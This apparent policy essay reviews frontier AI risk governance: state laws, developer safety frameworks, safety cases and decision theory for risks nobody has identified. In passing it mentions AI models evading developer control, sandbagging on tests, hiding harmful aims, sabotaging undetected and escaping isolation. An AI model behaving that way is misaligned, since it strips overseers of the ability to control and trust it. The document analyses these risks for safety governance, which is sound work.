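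California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that reports a low risk must be able to defend the claim.

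The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a model's subtly wrong medical advice killed 500 people over two years, the deaths would fall outside the definition because they would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed acts. A cyberattack using a new technique could fall within it if the general risk was foreseeable.

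New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later removed that rule, and the final law largely follows California's. Neither law sets a maximum level of risk or gives developers a procedure for risks they can't estimate.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the Californian and European rules. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, the company said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

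### OpenAI's named categories

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, tracks three categories of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI counts a risk as plausible only if somebody can identify a causal path to severe harm. A harm whose mechanism nobody has described can't meet that criterion on its own, although it may belong to a category that is already tracked.

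OpenAI also has research categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, such as long-range autonomy and deliberately underperforming on tests. These categories let OpenAI list suspected risks that it can't yet measure, but they don't limit how much risk those abilities may carry while the research continues.

OpenAI allows for new mechanisms of harm within the categories it tracks. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. It doesn't define "sufficiently" with a probability or an expected loss. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, accepts the remaining risk after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory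 Group.

OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI published separate guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such training of a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the complexity added by each new level of AI ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

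*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI plans to review safety cases. A staff member who didn't write the safety case writes a dissenting report on any gaps in it, with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

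The dissenting report is the part most likely to expose an unidentified hazard, because its author is asked to find what the others overlooked. But the author may overlook the same things, and still has to estimate a risk that may have no precedent. The guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a flaw in the computers that contain the model, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected training.

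The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use. OpenAI extended the idea in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions.

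Some of the protections in the November document limit harm whatever its cause. For example, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and tests this isolation by having its strongest models try to break out.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which explain how its models might cause severe harm, what protections are in place, and how much overall risk it believes remains. Assessing overall risk goes further than checking each danger separately. But Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

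Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on critical capability levels, which are the abilities a model would need to cause particular kinds of severe harm. The company derives them from the "main foreseeable paths" to such harm. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added systematic risk identification and explicit decisions about whether risks are acceptable. If a model reaches one of the levels, an internal governance body reviews a safety case before release. DeepMind has not published a numerical limit on the risk this body may accept.

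The table gives the answers for each set of rules. New York's are the same as California's.

| Rules | Search beyond a list? | State the remaining risk? | Who accepts it? | If nobody can estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | Yes, for each identified risk, in words or numbers | The company, by its own criteria | Safety margin, but no specific rule |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes, in documents | Executives | Record this and consider other ways to track it |
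| California | No | Summary of assessments | The company | No rule |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Partly, through research categories | Whether safeguards are sufficient | Chief executive or appointee | No general rule |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Yes, through a dissenting report | Yes, with an independent assessment | Senior leaders, each with a veto | No general rule |
| Anthropic | Looks for ways its models might cause severe harm | Yes, for overall risk | Company leadership | No automatic pause |
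| Google DeepMind | Yes | Whether the risk is acceptable | Governance body | No general rule |

Companies have sometimes acted cautiously when they could not finish an assessment. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Anthropic could do this because it had already identified the danger and prepared the protections.

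### How developers word their conclusions

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would pursue harmful aims of its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", which could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million. The report also gives no threshold for making a decision based on that description, so an assessor using Assurance 2.0 couldn't tell whether the risk was significant, minor or manageable.

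This conclusion accounts for unidentified hazards indirectly. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. If both are true, sabotage is less likely by any route, including one nobody has thought of. Anthropic did not consider these arguments sufficient on their own and also analyzed the most salient routes, such as planting hidden flaws in software. That analysis gives no assurance about routes it doesn't cover.

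The general arguments also cover only deliberate sabotage by the model. They would not reduce the chance of an accident or of an attack by someone who tricked the model into helping.

A developer can also report failures that its evaluations missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model designed to work on one problem for a long time. They saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

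This is roughly the procedure that NIST recommends for a previously unknown risk, and it worked here because the failures appeared early and somebody noticed them. The new tests make the same failures less likely to happen again. They are much less useful for estimating how many other kinds of failure remain, since OpenAI's earlier tests had also looked adequate until people used the model for longer tasks.

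### Do the frameworks allow for missed threats?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is the most direct criticism of these policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay, but the views are the writers' own. They reviewed five developers' frameworks and compared managing AI risk to crossing a minefield. People have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid stepping on those they can't yet detect. Collman and colleagues found that most companies attempted the first, some made progress on the second, and the third was "largely absent".

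They also found that no company stated how much residual risk it would accept or had a plan to estimate that risk. They wanted each company to publish numbers for every source of risk, including unknown ones, and to stop if the total exceeded what the expected benefits could justify.

In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the ability well enough. It also promised a "compelling case" that none of the threats it hadn't evaluated carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues replied that persuasion was an obvious counterexample. To keep its promise, Anthropic would have needed evidence that the risk from persuasion was small, which its lack of understanding could not provide.

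Part of the review is now out of date. It examined OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which the company replaced in April 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy too. The EU code, published a few months after the essay, requires acceptance criteria and a safety margin. The criticism about numerical limits on acceptable risk still holds, because OpenAI still has none, DeepMind has published none, and Anthropic's "very low" is not a number.

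The complaint about undetected mines has become less accurate for OpenAI, which now keeps models in training off the internet and uses several layers of protection. It still fairly describes how all three companies decide which dangers to assess.

Developers have practical reasons for using named categories of risk. Until they specify an ability, they can't build a test for it, prepare safeguards against it, or decide in advance when to use those safeguards. OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks are meant to pick out the risks that most need early preparation. A list also lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promises, which would be very hard if the company had promised to prevent all severe harm. These are good reasons to have a list, but they don't justify treating the risks outside it as small.

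Collman and colleagues argue that a company should publish its risk estimate even if it is a guess, and revise it as it learns more. This would usefully expose the company's assumptions to criticism, but it would not show that the risk was below a threshold, because experts could defend guesses that differ by a factor of a hundred. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

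### What researchers consider unsettled

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier AI and sorted the open problems by cause. Some persist because companies don't apply methods that experts already agree on, others because researchers disagree, and others because established methods don't fit the technology. They put identifying unknown risks and events with no historical precedent in the last group. A regulator therefore couldn't solve these problems just by ordering companies to follow existing standards.

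Records of past incidents help only a little. Most AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most probable or severe. Even a complete database would omit the kinds of incident that haven't happened yet.

By contrast, Ziosi and colleagues treat the inconsistent use of acceptance criteria as an implementation failure. Other industries, including aviation, have explicit limits on risk. In Britain, a yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI companies mostly use levels of ability instead, and often leave out the safety margins that the EU code requires. A company can use an ability level to decide when to add safeguards, but not to determine how likely harm is once they are in place.

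Companies also tend to accept risks one at a time. Researchers have not agreed on how to add up risks as different as a cyberattack, a biological weapon and the erosion of public trust, or on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Without a total, companies have no obvious place to add an allowance for risks nobody has identified.

Many developers instead estimate marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as its predecessor or a competitor's model. This is often easier to estimate, but small increases can accumulate. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor will be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every comparison looked acceptable. The comparison also misses any danger that both models share. If neither developer has noticed that danger, each can correctly report that its model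 adds little risk compared with the other's.

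## What should be decided when a doubt cannot be assessed?

When nobody can estimate the risk that a doubt poses, someone still has to decide whether to release the system, and current laws and frameworks mostly leave that decision to the company. The decision-maker could refuse the release, accept an upper limit on the risk instead of an estimate, narrow the release until such a limit can be set, or openly accept the doubt and take responsibility for the result. Assurance 2.0 supports some of these options better than others.

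### Four possible rulings

If a safety case has to show that its risks are tolerable, a case containing a doubt that nobody can assess should be refused. Bloomfield and Rushby let a doubt stay in a finished case only if its assessed risk is tolerable, and they don't explain what to do when nobody can assess it. But a strict reader would treat such a doubt as significant, meaning above the threshold of concern, because nobody has shown that its risk is tolerable, and the case would fail. That wouldn't mean the system was dangerous, so "insufficient to make a judgment", one of the verdicts they offer assessors, fits better here than "unsafe".

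Refusing approval can protect people from a harm that nobody has described. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly rejected it because the evidence of safety was poor. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects, which doctors abroad reported late in 1961. It injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States, where the company had distributed it only for trials.

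The text best supports accepting an upper limit on the risk, because Bloomfield and Rushby require only that it be well below the threshold. The refund account capped at $50,000 meets this requirement for a $1 million threshold, however likely the loss is. Accepting a limit conflicts with the strict reading only if that reading requires estimates of both likelihood and severity.

Narrowing the release also has some support. Developers may respond to a serious doubt by revising the argument or the system, and in Assurance 2.0 the system includes its surroundings. A developer could therefore replace "safe for public release" with "safe in 20 hospitals for three months, with a pharmacist checking every prescription". Barrett and colleagues point out that people can be more confident in a weaker claim. Using those three months to look for harms that nobody has imagined would extend the method.

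Accepting a doubt that nobody has assessed departs furthest from Bloomfield and Rushby's report. They want people to accept doubts consciously and record them, but the body of the report allows only doubts whose risk somebody has assessed as tolerable. Its summary describes some residual risks as "acceptable or unavoidable", and a developer might cite "unavoidable" to justify accepting an unassessed doubt. Naming an executive who will answer for the decision may make that executive more careful, and it gives others someone to question. It doesn't make harm less likely, and the people at risk may never have agreed to the decision.

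### Would a strict rule forbid everything?

The main objection to refusal is that any new technology may have unidentified hazards, so a strict rule would forbid all new technologies. The rule partly avoids this problem because it covers only credible doubts, not bare possibilities. But when a technology is very unlike earlier ones, its novelty alone may justify a credible doubt, so the rule is workable only if it can distinguish between new technologies.

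Scale is one way to distinguish between doubts that cannot be assessed. A company can sell 500 bicycles with a new type of brake before it sells 500,000, which limits how many people the first 500 can injure. But a small loss per unit can still add up to a large one. One leaking refrigerator did almost nothing to the ozone layer, but hundreds of millions of CFC products seriously damaged it.

When a doubt cannot be assessed, it also matters whether the action can be reversed. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) describes a hypothetical conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus but not whether it will also eat native plants. The example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the real moth was a great success. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads to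 eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles, poisoned native predators and spread across the north of the country. Nobody could recall the toads, whereas people digging up cactus by hand instead of releasing the moth could have stopped at any time.

Relevant experience helps too. Before releasing the moth, scientists tested whether its caterpillars would eat other plants, while the toads' sponsors did little comparable testing. But even the moth's good record applied only to places that, like Australia, have no native cacti. The moth later reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti.

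A strict rule would therefore allow many new technologies, but it would usually forbid a large, irreversible release of something very unlike its predecessors. Forbidding it might be a mistake if the benefits were large enough. An AI system that finds flaws in software could help attackers, but it could also help hospitals repair their systems before an attack. Bloomfield and Rushby's test is only whether the risk is low enough, so these benefits count only if they influence where people set the threshold. A decision-maker could reasonably tolerate more risk from a cancer drug than from a new sweetener, but should still set the threshold first. Claims about benefits need evidence too, because a developer that can't predict how people will misuse a new ability may not be able to predict how much good they will do with it either.

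### The precautionary principle

The argument about refusal resembles a longer-running dispute over the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't forbid any technology. Stronger versions of the principle require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe, which is close to the strict reading of Assurance 2.0.

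The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too. If a government bans a nuclear plant, for example, people may burn more coal. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. This is a good objection to applying the principle to every risk, though Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes.

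The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, in which people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they lack reliable probabilities, would lose little by forgoing the possible gains, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic.

An assistant that can lose at most $50,000 in refunds doesn't meet these conditions, because its worst outcome is tolerable. A leading AI model with strong cyber abilities might meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. People disagree about whether they would give up little by refusing it, but they would give up much less with a delay of a few months than with a permanent ban, so the case for a delay is stronger. Nobody can check whether a harm is realistic if nobody has described it, so the evidence has to come from what the system can do and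 what it can reach.

### Decision theory for outcomes nobody has conceived

In standard decision theory, people list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Steele and Stefánsson call it "limited awareness" when people leave out a possibility that matters, either because science hasn't discovered it or because they forgot it.

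The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all possibility, "something else happens". If possibility i has probability pᵢ and loss lᵢ, and the catch-all has probability p₀ and loss l₀, then

expected loss = Σ pᵢlᵢ + p₀l₀

This shows how large p₀ and l₀ would have to be to change the decision, though it doesn't provide their values. Suppose a release has benefits of $30 million and an expected loss of $5 million from known risks. The catch-all would reverse the decision if p₀ × l₀ were above $25 million, for example if there were more than a 1% chance of losing $2.5 billion. People can then argue about whether that is plausible for this system.

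Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective and conclude that ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise probabilities as evidence arrives, can't handle new possibilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. She thinks people who become aware of something new have learned to make finer distinctions. On this view, a new kind of attack was always part of the catch-all "something else", and discovering it separates it from the rest. Even if she is right, assessors have to find a value for p₀.

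The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider how beliefs should change after a discovery. Under their rule, the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so that for any two old possibilities A and B

P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P′ the probability after it. Suppose that investigators think a service failed because of faulty hardware (60%) or a software bug (40%). They then learn of a type of attack they had never considered, and give it 25%. The other two explanations fall to 45% and 30%, keeping the ratio of three to two. The rule doesn't determine the 25%, and it gives no advice before the discovery.

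Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general rule, because a new thought can also change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. For example, the investigators might realise that this hardware tends to fail in hot weather. If the failure happened on a cold day, they should now favour the bug.

Karni and Vierø (2014) also model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. They derive from a person's choices how likely that person thinks such a discovery is, and how good or bad the person expects the unknown consequences to be. A company's board could use this to check whether its choices are consistent. But a board that always assumed unknown consequences would be harmless could be consistent and still reckless.

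Steele and Stefánsson's own account is more useful before a release. They argue that people can often predict that they will become aware of something new, even if they can't predict what it will be. One example is a plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which even its supporters admit could have consequences beyond present scientific knowledge. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people's present beliefs should match the beliefs they expect, on average, to hold once they are more aware. If engineers have usually had to double their risk estimates after a year of use, they should double their present estimate, but they need a record of similar systems to do this.

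Expecting to learn more can also justify a small release. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has a flaw nobody has imagined, and that the flaw would cost $400 million in a full release but only $4 million in a trial. The expected loss from a full release is $20 million. A trial delays the benefits, at a cost of $10 million, and reveals the flaw, if it exists, with probability r. If the developer goes ahead whenever the trial reveals nothing, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

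10 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × (1 − r) × 400 = 30.2 − 20r

The trial is worthwhile if r is above 0.51. The trial would be a poor choice for a flaw that takes years to appear or that only a determined attacker would find.

### Recording the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a sentencing statement, which gives their verdict on the system and the reasons for it. In it, they state in the first person that they understand the system and how much depends on the decision. They also say whether they can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, which doubts they explored, what evidence could prove them wrong, and how they dealt with their own biases.

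If nobody can assess an important doubt, the safety case is insufficient. An executive who releases the system anyway should explain why in a separate statement, so that readers don't mistake the decision to take a risk for evidence that the risk is small.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four co-authors proposed that decision-makers also show that they understand what they are approving. They explain that companies increasingly rush these decisions, and that AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

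Under the proposal, the decision-maker writes a personal understanding statement. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of a wrong decision, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than another. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each topic, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers may rely on someone else's understanding if they explain why that person deserves their trust.

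The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker doesn't fully understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. An executive may not need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on understanding the item, the executive must resolve the problem, justify relying on someone who understands it, or not decide. Nobody understands a harm that hasn't been described, but someone may still understand a limit on the loss, so the register is a reason to prefer limiting or refusing over open acceptance.

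### Trying the method on two decisions

Four people spent 12 weeks trying the method on RobotCorp, the fictional robot manufacturer with the AI coding agent. They played the domain experts and decision-makers themselves. The company requires a very low risk of physical injury and less than $10 million of harm from faulty code.

The original decision was whether to use the agent throughout the company. The team found serious defeaters, so it limited the agent to product development and added further controls. It then replaced the deployment decision with one about whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. This narrowing avoided approving a system without evidence, but it also postponed the decision about company-wide use. One participant worried that RobotCorp might face an endless series of similar decisions, and would eventually have to choose while still uncertain about safety.

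Two of the recorded doubts concern unidentified harms. One entry in the register covers ways the agent could fail that nobody can list. The participant only partly understood these failures but needed to understand them to make the decision, so relied on an argument that limits severity whatever the hazard. That argument was unfinished because the team had not yet gathered evidence that the new controls worked. The other doubt was that using the agent might change employees' behaviour in ways nobody could foresee, which challenged the claim that the team had identified every residual risk. The team rated this doubt as highly severe and wrote that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it.

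The register also showed gaps in ordinary matters. The participant who examined the decision and its consequences did not understand at all where the target of 1 in 10,000 for the main safety claim came from, or what would be lost by declining or delaying deployment. Both mattered to the decision, and someone comparing the risk with the forgone benefits would have lacked an essential figure.

The team also tried the method on an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe and proposes a treaty to ban such AI. The team sketched the argument and its assumptions but didn't write a personal understanding statement. They suspected that nobody could dismiss every significant defeater to the argument, in which case the remaining doubts could not be fully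 assessed.

In an appendix on deep uncertainty, the team classifies decisions by whether the system exists, whether people can observe it and how fully they can test it. People can compare predictions with results when a system exists and can be tested thoroughly, but they have to rely on analogies and theory when it is unprecedented. For systems that don't yet exist, the team recommends decisions that increase understanding, for example through gradual deployment. Elsewhere in the report, the team notes that taking one step at a time may require the ability to recover from a bad one. If the book is right that the first failure would be final, there would be no chance to recover from a failed trial of superintelligence.

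The team devised tests of understanding but didn't run them. In one, an expert would plant errors in an analysis for the decision-maker to find. In another, the decision-maker would write a page about the system for a production-line operator, who would then answer questions about it. The trials therefore show that people can fill in the forms and that doing so can reveal gaps, but not whether a good statement indicates real understanding or leads to better decisions.

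### If companies cannot produce strong safety cases

Some AI safety researchers think companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which would show that even very capable systems carry almost no risk of catastrophe. Such a case might have to show that the most capable governments couldn't steal the model, and that the model wasn't hiding harmful aims. Suppose a company tolerates a 0.25% chance of catastrophe, and its best tests still leave a 3% chance that the model is hiding aims that would lead to one. The company would have to show that its safeguards could cut this risk to a twelfth, even if the model tried to defeat them. Earlier AI systems might speed up the work, but the company would need reasons to trust those systems too.

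Competition makes refusal less likely. A company might have to pause for years, and its rivals could overtake it in that time. If it considered itself more careful than its rivals, it might conclude that pausing would make the world less safe, and each rival could reach the same conclusion about itself.

Companies do sometimes pause, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. But that pause followed observed failures, so it is weak evidence that a company would stop for years because its safety argument was incomplete.

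If these researchers are right, many companies will accept doubts that they haven't assessed, perhaps without admitting it. An honest risk analysis would then be more useful than a safety case that claims too much. Researchers should also favour tests whose bad results would convince people outside the company, since a test changes little if the company would release the model whatever the result. Refusal would probably need a regulator or an agreement among companies to enforce it. The argument is mainly about extremely capable systems arriving within a few years, and is much less relevant to an assistant with a capped refund account.

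### The rulings applied to slow detection

The rulings differ, for example, on the doubt about detecting novel attacks within a day, which Barrett and colleagues raised in their version of the template from Goemans and colleagues. With the invented figures used earlier, the expected loss from slow detection could be $20 million or $2 billion a year. If the threshold is $100 million, the lower estimate passes and the higher one is twenty times the threshold.

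The developer could offer the model to the public through its own servers, publish the weights, or let 20 security firms use it for three months on isolated copies of their networks. Suppose the copies contain no customer data and the firms could lose at most $10 million in total.

| Ruling | Public access | Published weights | Isolated trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse without an estimate of likelihood and severity | No | No | No |
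| Settle for an upper limit | No, since there is no defensible limit | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the isolation holds |
| Narrow the release | Replace with the trial | Replace with the trial | Yes, if the isolation holds |
| Accept the doubt openly | Possible, with a named executive | Possible, but irreversible | Possible, but unnecessary if the limit holds |

In the isolated trial, slow detection matters much less, because even an attack that lasts six weeks can damage only the copies. The developer still has to show that the model can't escape and that employees can't leave with a dangerous new technique. Examiners can test the isolation by trying to break it, as OpenAI now does, but they would need other safeguards against a dishonest employee.

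A successful trial wouldn't settle whether to offer the model to the public. The 20 firms might discover accidental failures, but their use wouldn't show what millions of users, some of them criminals, would try. After three months, the developer might still be unable to put an upper limit on the loss from a public release. It would then have to keep access restricted, refuse to release the model, or name an executive to accept the doubt. That executive could later withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but not one whose weights have been published, and withdrawal wouldn't undo harm already done.
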